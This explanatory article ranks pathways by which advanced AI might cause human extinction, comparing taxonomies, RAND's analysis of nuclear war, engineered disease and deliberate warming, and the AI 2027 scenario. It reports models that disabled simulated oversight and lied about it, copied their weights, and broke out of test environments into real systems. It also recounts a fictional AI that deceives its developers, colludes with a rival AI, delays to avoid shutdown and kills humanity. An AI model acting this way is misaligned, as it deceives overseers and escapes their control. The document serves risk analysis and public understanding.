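# How advanced AI could cause human extinction: ranking the pathways and allowing for those nobody can foresee

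## What a ranking of extinction pathways is about

Human extinction from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems, acting on their own or used by people, kill every human. Specialists argued about it mostly among themselves for years, but in September 2026 the argument reached a much larger public. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

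Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%, in a post that Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

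Several outlets misreported the time window. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* opened by attributing a warning about "this decade" to Coxon, Hubinger and a third colleague. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" in its subheading, though the article itself gets the phrase right. Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributes the result to Coxon, whose sentence gave no percentage. The error matters because a 10% risk over four years means a much higher risk in each year than a 10% risk over ten.

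Most of the risk Hubinger described comes from systems that nobody has built yet. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and research. He expects it to arise from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those do the next round. He said explicitly that he did not mean the models people use today. He called the risk from those low and pointed to Anthropic's latest Risk Report, in which the company grades the dangers of its own models. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August.

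### What AI systems can do in late 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) is the fullest recent assessment of the gap, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It examines "loss of control", a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems would need abilities that could undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to deploy the systems somewhere that gave them the opportunity.

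Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but at levels too low to bring it about. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. One model, given the chance, copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). But models could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves in the real world, such as passing a cloud provider's identity checks. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, lost track of their progress on long jobs and often could not adapt to surprises.

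Some of that is already out of date. In February, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December, the strongest public models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Over the summer, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that one of the targets was the AI company Hugging Face. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, said nobody had asked the models to do this. Nolan also reported that OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

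The breakouts weaken the part of the February picture about gaining access to real systems, but they do not amount to loss of control. Both companies afterwards paused some evaluations and added monitoring, which they could do only because they were still in charge. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published the same week as Coxon's resignation, still listed long-term planning, concealment and resistance to shutdown among the things AI would have to get much better at.

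The finding on loss of control also doesn't show that AI is safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Some disasters also don't require loss of control, since a person who wants to use AI to make a weapon would prefer a system that follows instructions.

Experts who accept all of this evidence still disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Some of those Bengio and colleagues cite consider it plausible. Others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

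### Extinction and its neighbors

Human extinction means that no human beings remain alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction. Even a remnant too small to sustain itself is not yet extinct, and concluding that it would die out requires further assumptions about biology, the remaining technology and what the survivors might try. Near-extinction would be the worst event in human history, but it would leave people who might recover, and a sequence of events that reliably stops there is not a pathway to extinction.

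The collapse of civilization is different from extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as a large and persistent decline in the capacities, from industry to institutions, that sustain present-day global civilization. Large populations could survive such a decline, and humanity would not be extinct even if recovery took centuries or never came.

AI takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Those systems could then do anything from killing people to leaving them mostly alone.

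Humanity could also lose its influence permanently without any seizure of power. People might hand one decision after another to systems that do the job better, until they can no longer realistically take those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki note that humans in that condition could be numerous and materially prosperous. Some writers would call this outcome as bad as extinction, or nearly so, because it closes off what humanity might have become. That is a value judgment, and the two outcomes are still different events that call for different evidence.

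Humans live scattered across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction by wrecking the world economy, or by taking charge of it, therefore has to explain how everyone would die, including the most isolated and self-sufficient people.

Published estimates of the risk seldom make these distinctions. The usual shorthand is "p(doom)", the probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for arriving at a number. Even a carefully worded question can combine different outcomes. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment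 of the human species". Someone who expects AI to sideline humanity but leave everyone alive should give a high answer, and so should someone who expects everyone to die, so the results don't show which outcome a respondent expects.

Other sources combine the outcomes differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus counts "almost extinction" along with extinction. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who defines his own p(doom) as the odds of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone". Marks, replying to Coxon, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Hubinger's phrase, "kill all humans", is unusual in referring only to extinction.

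News coverage then presents the numbers together as if they measured the same thing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) sets a 10–20% estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, beside a 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hinton's estimate is for extinction, while Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which could include many futures in which people survive. The same article quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, who separates losing control from what might follow. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and in that case "most people could die". He describes the deaths only as a possibility, and the death of most people would still leave survivors.

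Mixed figures still carry some information about extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki write the combined event as a union,

E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency,

where the terms stand for biological extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent loss of human agency. A union is at least as probable as any of its members. Whenever a p(doom) includes extinction among its outcomes, then, it sets a ceiling on that person's probability of extinction. The true figure could sit just under the ceiling or far below it, and the p(doom) alone gives no way to tell.

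### How likely, by which pathway, and what if nobody can say

A *pathway* is a sequence of events leading from advanced AI to human extinction. Once we specify extinction as the outcome in question, the September argument involves three questions: how likely AI is to cause extinction, which pathway extinction would take if it did, and what follows if nobody can name a convincing pathway.

Hubinger gave a number for the likelihood but, as GDN Online observed, did not explain how AI systems might wipe people out. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) made a related complaint about Coxon's post, which she found vague and without specific examples that the public or regulators could act on. That is a fair objection to a call for policy, because legislators need to know what to restrict. It is less clear how the lack of a described pathway should affect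 a probability estimate. The omission may show that the danger is imaginary, or perhaps people should not expect to foresee the methods of something much more capable than they are. Repeating a percentage does not settle that dispute, which needs separate treatment.

Ranking pathways means supposing that AI has in fact killed everyone and asking how it most probably happened. The tool for this is conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. In notation, P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. To get from a pathway's share of the imagined extinctions to its probability in the real world, multiply the share by the total risk:

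P(extinction by this pathway) = P(extinction) × P(this pathway | extinction)

If the total risk is 10% and one pathway accounts for 30% of it, that pathway has a probability of 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%.

People can disagree widely about the total probability and still agree on the ranking. Someone who thinks Hubinger's figure is ten times too high could divide every pathway's probability by ten, which would leave the order unchanged. People who agree on the total may also have quite different events in mind.

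A 30% share means that 30% of the imagined extinctions happened through this pathway, not that the pathway, once under way, has a 30% chance of killing everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki concentrate on that second probability, P(extinction | the process has begun). They start from a hazardous process and ask how probable it is that humanity survives it. A pathway's rank depends on both how likely it is to start and how likely it is to kill everyone once it has. A likely disaster that almost always leaves survivors could therefore rank far below an improbable one that hardly anyone would live through.

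Shares also have to add up to 100%, so each imagined extinction must count only once, even when several dangers contribute to it, as when a cyberattack sets off a war. For the same reason, the list needs an entry for pathways that nobody has described, since leaving them out would inflate the shares of the dangers people have thought of.

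## Drawing up the list of pathways

People have sorted the pathways to extinction by who intends the killing, by what does the killing, or by the order in which protections fail. A list that is complete in one of these respects may leave out the others entirely.

### Who intends the killing

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician in Toronto, wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to answer people who hear that AI could end humanity and ask "But how?" They use the word "omnicide" for an event that kills all or almost all humans. They first separate unintentional omnicides from intentional ones, then divide the intentional ones by whether the intent to kill came from a state, another human institution such as a company, human individuals, or an AI system itself.

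Each of the five categories is illustrated with a story. For states, rival countries hand border defense to fleets of drones with hard-coded red lines, and each automatic response crosses another red line until the war is global. For institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens, having kept a vaccine for its own staff as a bargaining chip. For individuals, people who want humanity extinct rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have fixed the flaws in their plan. For AI, systems that have already taken control build an economy that doesn't need people, then harvest the living world, including humans, for materials and fuel. In the unintentional case, a machine economy gradually crowds people out.

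The five categories cover every omnicide because the branches at each split cover all the possibilities. Either an intent to kill contributed or it did not, and any such intent belongs either to an AI or to humans, who act through a state, through some other organization or on their own. Safety engineers use the same principle in fault tree analysis, where they put the failure they want to avoid at the root and test a condition at each branch.

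In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) had already used this method to sort harms to whole societies. They asked whether one group of the technology's creators was accountable, what it expected and what it intended. They criticized an older taxonomy for assuming that an AI system's creators share a single intention, since there may be no such intention when many systems built for different purposes interact. Their first category therefore covers harms with no unified creator, and they describe it as a hedge against gaps in the other five.

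Even a list that leaves nothing out can count an event twice. If a state and an AI both intend to kill, the event matches two categories. To avoid double counting, Critch and Tsimerman put each event in the first category it matches, in the order above: unintentional, states, institutions, individuals, AI. Each category's share therefore depends partly on the order. Suppose that out of 100 imagined extinctions, 30 involve intent by a state and 50 involve intent by an AI, including 10 that involve both. Putting states first assigns 30 to states and 40 to AI, while putting AI first assigns 20 to states and 50 to AI. Because AI comes last in the published order, its category includes only cases in which no human intent to kill played a part, so its share understates how often an AI intends to kill people.

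"Intent" also covers unintended deaths that result from an intended killing. Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a person who sets out to kill one victim and kills others as well counts as having murdered them all. A government that meant to kill only enemy soldiers therefore still belongs in the category for states if its war ends up killing everyone, even if it would have been horrified by the result.

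### What does the killing

Most people who ask how AI could cause human extinction probably expect a list of means, such as nuclear war or engineered disease. Such a list is easier to test because each entry can be checked against physical facts. Researchers can study whether enough food would grow after a nuclear war, or how a disease would reach an isolated island, without first settling who was responsible. They can't test "intentional omnicide by institutions" in a comparable way because it does not specify what the institution did.

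Nothing guarantees that a list of means is complete. Unlike the answers to a yes-or-no question, the entries in "nuclear war, disease or climate change" don't cover every possibility, and adding more entries doesn't fix that. Researchers who examine entries one at a time can test only methods that somebody has described. In Scientific American, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, reported that a team there hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Support for that hypothesis would be informative about the scenarios the team examined, but a more capable planner might come up with others.

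Adding a catch-all entry for "everything else" makes the list complete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included one in *Existential Risks* (2002), an early and influential survey of threats to humanity's future. He listed eleven ways intelligent life from Earth might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability, though he offered the order as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and runaway global warming last. He put "Something unforeseen" seventh, above asteroids and natural disease, because it would be "foolish to be confident" that people had already thought of every significant risk. He added the same entry to each of his three other lists, which cover futures in which intelligent life survives but loses most of its potential.

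Bostrom kept supernovae and supervolcanoes out of his catch-all because people had foreseen them and he thought them too unlikely to list. That is reasonable for a survey, but it leaves those hazards with no entry. If the shares have to add up to 100%, the catch-all must hold both the described methods that the author left off and the *unlisted pathways*, which are on nobody's list. A longer list could move the described methods out of the catch-all, but an unlisted pathway has to stay there until somebody thinks of it.

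Pathways missing from a list are easily confused with pathways nobody has thought of. In 2019 Clarke and colleagues asked researchers for the probabilities of five AI scenarios and of "Other", and the median answer for "Other" was 20%. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, reviewed what the respondents had written about "Other" and created new categories for dangers they described, such as failures in automated infrastructure and the slow erosion of values. So at least some of that 20% stood for dangers that respondents could describe but the survey had not listed. The figure does not measure how much probability they gave to pathways nobody has thought of, and how much one should give is a separate question.

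### The order in which protections fail

A list can also follow an extinction from beginning to end. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the process into an origin, a scaling phase in which the damage becomes global, and an endgame in which it reaches everyone. Something could stop it at each stage: prevention, response, or humanity's resilience once most people are dead. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is then

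p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Both g and e are conditional on the stage before.

A list of means tends to hide the endgame. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, something that kills everyone directly must be present everywhere, travel with people wherever they go, or involve an actor who deliberately tries to reach them all. (They set aside reaching everyone by chance as too unlikely.) An indirect cause must ruin the environment people live in or remove some ability that humanity needs in the long run.

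Nuclear war could lead to extinction in at least two ways. In one, a false alarm starts the war and a nuclear winter kills everyone. In the other, a conventional war escalates and some people survive, but civilization never recovers, and centuries later an avoidable disaster kills all their descendants. A list of pathways sorted by means would put both under "nuclear war", even though the argument for the first depends on climate and crops and the argument for the second depends on whether societies can rebuild.

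Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, apply this kind of analysis to AI and divide it more finely. Their sequence for an acute catastrophe runs as follows:

1. AI contributes to a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilization.
6. Preservation or recovery fails.
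7. Humanity reaches a permanent endpoint, such as extinction.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step from one stage to the next needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not carry over to another. Someone who claims that a failure will spread has to identify the dependencies that carry it, for example from electricity to communications to food supply, and explain why the backups would fail too. Someone who claims that intervention will fail has to address the possibility of switching the system off. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that this often works. It may not work if other copies are still running, if people have already acted on the system's output, or if essential services would stop along with it. Some stages can happen together, and some pathways skip one.

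Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability of extinction. They define scores for several pathways but say that nobody has calibrated them and that no established model converts such scores into the probability of a catastrophe. The late stages are the hardest to estimate, because nobody can run an experiment that ends in extinction, and recovery from a local accident is little evidence of how recovery from a global one would go. Sienicki and Sienicki would rather have researchers measure narrower things, such as the probability of noticing a specified dangerous behavior in time, or of stopping it once it is noticed.

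That restraint is sensible for their purpose, but it means that their framework cannot rank anything without numbers from somewhere else. A sequence is also most likely to mislead when someone supplies those numbers. Suppose someone judges that prevention, response and resilience each have an even chance of stopping a typical hazard. Multiplying the chances of failure gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But an AI capable enough to get past the first protection is probably harder to stop than a typical hazard. If it would get past each of the other two nine times in ten, the answer is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 40%. The formula is correct in both cases, but the first estimate ignores what the earlier failures reveal about the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that safeguards that look separate may fail together because they rely on the same infrastructure, institutions or information.

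### One event under all three schemes

A hypothetical case shows how the schemes differ. A government at war orders its military AI to launch a nuclear attack on enemy cities. The AI has aims of its own that it could pursue more easily without people. It carries out the order and then, while the survivors are struggling to organize, releases an engineered disease that kills them all.

| Scheme | Classification | Reason |
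|---|---|---|
| Intent (Critch and Tsimerman) | States | The government and the AI both intended to kill, and states come earlier in the tree |
| Means | Nuclear war or engineered disease | The event matches both, so the list needs a rule, such as choosing whatever killed the last survivors |
| Sequence (Sienicki and Sienicki) | An AI with hostile aims controls weapons; the war spreads; nobody removes the AI's access in time; the survivors cannot withstand the disease | Each step needs its own argument |

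The first-match rule counts this event only under states, although many readers would call it extinction by a misaligned AI. If the AI had started the war without a government order, the event would count under AI instead, but its entry on the list of means would stay the same.

Now suppose that the government did give the order, but the AI killed the survivors by some method no human had ever thought of. The event stays under "states", but on the list of means it moves from disease to the catch-all. In the sequence, most of the argument for the last step is lost, because nobody can explain in physical terms why people could not survive a method that nobody can describe. The only argument left is a general one, based on the AI's abilities and its determination to leave no one alive.

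A list that covers every possible intent can therefore have a place for an unforeseen method without containing any information about it. Critch and Russell illustrate the general point with a deliberately useless scheme that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Its two categories cover every possible disaster. Sorting by intent is far more useful, because it suggests whom to watch and what to regulate, but it is just as uninformative about method. Critch and Tsimerman's stories include particular weapons only as illustrations, so showing that the pathogens in the robotics story would leave survivors would refute that story without ruling out the category it belongs to.

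Combining the two lists gives each category of intent its own list of means, with its own catch-all for unforeseen methods. "An unforeseen method used by a terrorist group" and "an unforeseen method used by a superintelligence" are then separate entries, and they should have separate estimates because a superintelligence is much more likely to find a method that people have missed.

### Faults to look for

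Overlapping entries cause the most error when someone adds up the probabilities. Bostrom describes a "direct" method of estimating humanity's chance of survival: assign a probability to each kind of disaster, add them together and subtract the total from one. This works only if no disaster appears under two headings. His own list has entries for a badly programmed superintelligence and for a genetically engineered biological agent, and a superintelligence that killed people with an engineered virus would seem to belong under both. If each entry had a probability of 10%, including 4 percentage points for cases that fit both, the sum would be 20% but the correct figure would be 16%. Sienicki and Sienicki also list broad dangers, from cyberattacks to concentration of power, and say that their classes overlap. This causes no error in their work because they don't add the classes up.

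Many overlaps come from mixing motives with means. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) opens with AI designing an unstoppable disease, unleashing a nuclear war or turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories. The paper clips come from a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many as possible. That goal gives the AI a motive for getting rid of people, but it would still need a means, which could well be a disease. Axios' explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* has a similar problem. Its two broad paths, people weaponizing AI and people losing control of it, are about who is responsible, and biological and chemical weapons appear under both. It also calls recursive self-improvement "another feared pathway", although that is a way for an AI to become powerful and doesn't itself kill anyone. A single imagined extinction could appear in that article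 three times. If two entries could both be true of the same event, they belong on separate lists, or the list needs a rule like Critch and Tsimerman's.

Outcomes short of extinction are harder to spot because they are often listed alongside ones that would kill everyone. Axios includes AI centralizing power in a way that brings down civilization. Martin's scheme has one branch for human extinction and another in which people survive under a stable social order that permanently limits what humanity can become. The permanent endpoint in Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence need not be extinction either.

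Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy has the same fault, even though its subject is killing. Their definition includes events that kill "almost all" humans. In their stories, the drone war kills almost everyone, the robotics company's pathogens kill most people, and the rehearsed attack kills "most or all". The story about AI intent is the only one in which something clearly goes on to exterminate the survivors. Their definition is also too narrow in one respect, because they deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do count an environmental change that pushes births below replacement among the ways humanity could end.

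## Testing nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a conclusive extinction scenario. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team expected humans' numbers, adaptability and spread across the planet to defeat any method an AI might use.

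The researchers asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone and left aside whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, so a war that killed billions would not refute the hypothesis. They were examining the probability of extinction if an AI attempts it by a given means, although they never put a number on it. A low probability would reassure even someone who expects AI to turn hostile.

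The team chose nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change because people commonly regard these as threats to humanity's existence. From the three cases they drew up a list of what an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough;
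- the ability to keep running without humans to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail, though Vermeer added that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. One of the four is the ability to run without humans. AI systems depend on people who operate power stations and repair data centers, and those people would be among the dead. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's judgment that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. An AI that attacked before it could run without humans would therefore disable itself while some people were still alive.

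### Nuclear war

RAND's finding on nuclear war was the most reassuring of the three. The team considered whether AI could start one if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make those decisions, or if it gained control of weapons without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

Vermeer argues in Scientific American that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world, of which there are more than 12,000 across nine countries. People live too far apart for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

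Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, an effect known as nuclear winter, and harvests would fail. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that a 2022 modeling study led from Rutgers University estimated more than two billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than five billion from one between Russia and the United States.

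The model's largest war, fought with 4,400 warheads, leaves about a billion people alive at the end of the second year. The countries it covers had 6.7 billion people in 2010, the year it uses for population. The war kills 360 million of them directly, and another 5.3 billion run out of food. The number of survivors could fall further, because harvests are worst in the third and fourth years and because an AI that controlled every warhead could start a larger war. But the losses are uneven. In the model, Australia could still feed its people even if international food trade stopped, and humanity would die out only if every such refuge failed.

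The estimate of five billion deaths could be wrong by a wide margin. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, a rival group of modelers expects the fires to produce less soot and the soot to spread less widely, which would make the famine milder. The US Congress commissioned a study of the question in 2021, and scientists still disagreed four years later, according to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate? Scientists Are Divided* (2025). The study itself, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), finds the greatest uncertainty in how the fires would burn, what they would emit, and how people would respond to the shortages, since survivors might share food or fight over it. These uncertainties give little reason to think that everyone would die.

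The comparison with the asteroid is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knows how much soot it would take to kill every human, so a nuclear winter could have milder effects than the asteroid did and still kill everyone. Researchers also disagree about whether such an asteroid would kill everyone today. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that some expect a few populations would survive. Like RAND, they conclude that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but they add that it would badly damage the world's ability to cope with other threats.

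Both assessments rest on the arsenals that exist now. The world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s, over five times as many as today. A new arms race or an AI with its own factories would change both assessments.

### Climate change and deliberate warming

The RAND team found that AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move to wherever they could still live, if necessary to the poles. Other researchers mostly agree about ordinary warming but are less confident about the extremes. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill judged the direct risk of extinction very low. Kemp and colleagues replied that researchers have neglected the worst cases. In one model, for example, very high levels of carbon dioxide break up a type of cloud that cools the Earth, adding another 8°C of warming.

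Deliberate warming could use industrial greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that a quantity smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The falsification is only "potential" because the hypothesis is about AI, and the team could not say how AI would cause the warming.

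The team looked for a way to warm the planet enough to kill everyone and found that manufactured chemicals could do it. This avoids the main weakness of nuclear war as a means of extinction, because a change to the whole atmosphere reaches even the most remote island without anyone having to target it. But somebody would have to organize chemical production on an enormous scale while hiding its purpose, and then hide the effects as the planet warmed. The team concluded that this could not happen by accident.

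RAND's list of minimum capabilities for deliberate warming includes large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction, but leaves out one of the four general requirements, the ability to run without human maintainers. The gases would keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped working. An AI that cared more about ending humanity than about its own survival could therefore succeed without meeting that requirement.

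The evidence for this finding is weaker than for the one on nuclear war, whose effects several research groups have modeled for decades. This finding rests largely on one team's calculation, which could contain a mistake. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins discuss warming as a by-product of human activity, so their work provides no independent check on deliberate warming.

### Engineered disease and the last survivors

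The RAND team could not decide whether engineered disease was likely to cause extinction, but would not rule it out. Vermeer's article calls engineered disease a "plausible" extinction threat, which is compatible with the report because a threat can be plausible without being likely.

The survivor arithmetic is simple. If N people are alive and a fraction d of them die, the number left is

survivors = N × (1 − d).

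With eight billion people and 99.99% dead, that gives 8,000,000,000 × 0.0001, or 800,000 survivors. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the species. Each additional nine in the death rate divides the number of survivors by ten:

| Share of humanity that dies | Survivors out of eight billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
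| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

To bring the expected number of survivors below one, the death rate would have to exceed 99.9999999875%, far above anything in recorded human experience. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. The same rate worldwide would leave 800 million people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

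The table gives d, the share of all humans who die, rather than lethality, the share of infected people who die. If a disease infects a fraction i of humanity and kills a fraction f of those it infects, then d = i × f. A disease that killed everyone it infected but failed to infect one person in a thousand would leave eight million people alive.

This is why the RAND team saw isolated people as the main obstacle. They thought deliberate design could probably bring lethality close to 100%, and that AI could help a disease spread quickly around the world. But communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and an AI would then have to infect them or kill them some other way.

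People who avoid infection would also be better off than those who survive it. If one person in 10,000 lives through the disease, a city of a million is left with about 100 people and no working services. An island that the disease never reaches keeps its whole population, farms, boats and skills. A few such places could matter more for humanity's recovery than a much larger number of scattered survivors.

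*How would AI actually kill all humans?*, a September 2026 article from the Australian Human Rights Institute, ranks five extinction scenarios. In it, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, gives another reason for doubt. He says very lethal diseases can limit their own spread, because people who die quickly have less time to infect others. This is a good reason to expect natural outbreaks to stop short of extinction. It also makes extinction by deliberate attack harder, but doesn't rule it out, because the attacker would know about the problem and look for a way around it.

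An attack with an engineered disease is much more likely than extinction from one. The RAND team thought that various human groups could plausibly carry out such an attack in the future. A group that succeeded could cause the worst pandemic in history and still have no way to find the people who had hidden from the disease.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Part of the concern about AI and disease is that AI will let untrained people do work that used to require experts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies'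 safety filters turned off. Both groups spent eight weeks on biology tasks that required skills with both peaceful and harmful uses, without an expert's help.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The low completion rates also made it hard for the trial to detect a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group to succeed. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the novices' success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it, so the lack of a significant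 difference in the trial doesn't show that AI makes no difference.

The 2025 result can't show what later models would do. The best models of December 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do, or of what would happen if someone connected AI to laboratory automation tools. The result can serve as a baseline for new trials, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that current models are safe.

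The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some respects. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials or combine the separate tasks into a complete project. Someone who did well in the trial could still fail at those steps.

Even a trial with the latest models would test only the beginning of the pathway. If it found that AI turned every novice into a competent laboratory worker, that would mean attacks and a terrible pandemic were more likely. But to cause extinction by disease, an actor would still have to find and reach people on remote islands, and a trial with novices tells us very little about whether a superintelligence could do that.

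### An AI that no longer needs people

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an AI that meets all four of RAND's requirements. In one of its two endings, called "race", everybody dies. Researchers at an American company find signs that their most advanced AI is working against them, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. The AI then designs a successor to serve its own interests.

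By late 2027 the successor could perhaps seize power openly, but it waits because people might still switch it off. It becomes a trusted adviser to the government and persuades the military that China is building terrifying weapons. China's leading AI makes the same case to Beijing about the United States. Both countries build zones full of automated factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The two AIs, supposedly rivals, secretly agree to cooperate against the humans they work for.

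By 2030 the robots' factories have spread across much of the land and sea, and the remaining people are in the way. The AI kills most of them with engineered diseases. Drones then hunt down the rest, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

In this order of events, the obstacles RAND identified are gone before the killing starts. Robots run the power supply and the data centers, so the AI can keep running after people die. They can also search for isolated survivors for as long as it takes. Disease causes most of the deaths in the story, but would not have caused extinction without the robots. Classifying the ending as "engineered disease" would leave out the years of persuasion and factory building that made it possible.

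The AI in the story also starts out wanting to grow and do research, not to exterminate humanity. It decides to kill people once they obstruct those goals. RAND's requirement that an AI have the objective of causing extinction is easier to meet if extinction can be a step towards another goal.

None of this shows that the story is likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player, and say they are not particularly attached to this version of events. The plot requires the AI to deceive its developers for years, two governments to give it control of their industry and armies, and robot production to grow extraordinarily fast. If any of these didn't happen, that could save humanity. But an AI that controlled a robot economy would have the time and the means to reach the last survivors, so anyone who thinks AI could never reach them has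 to dispute these earlier events.
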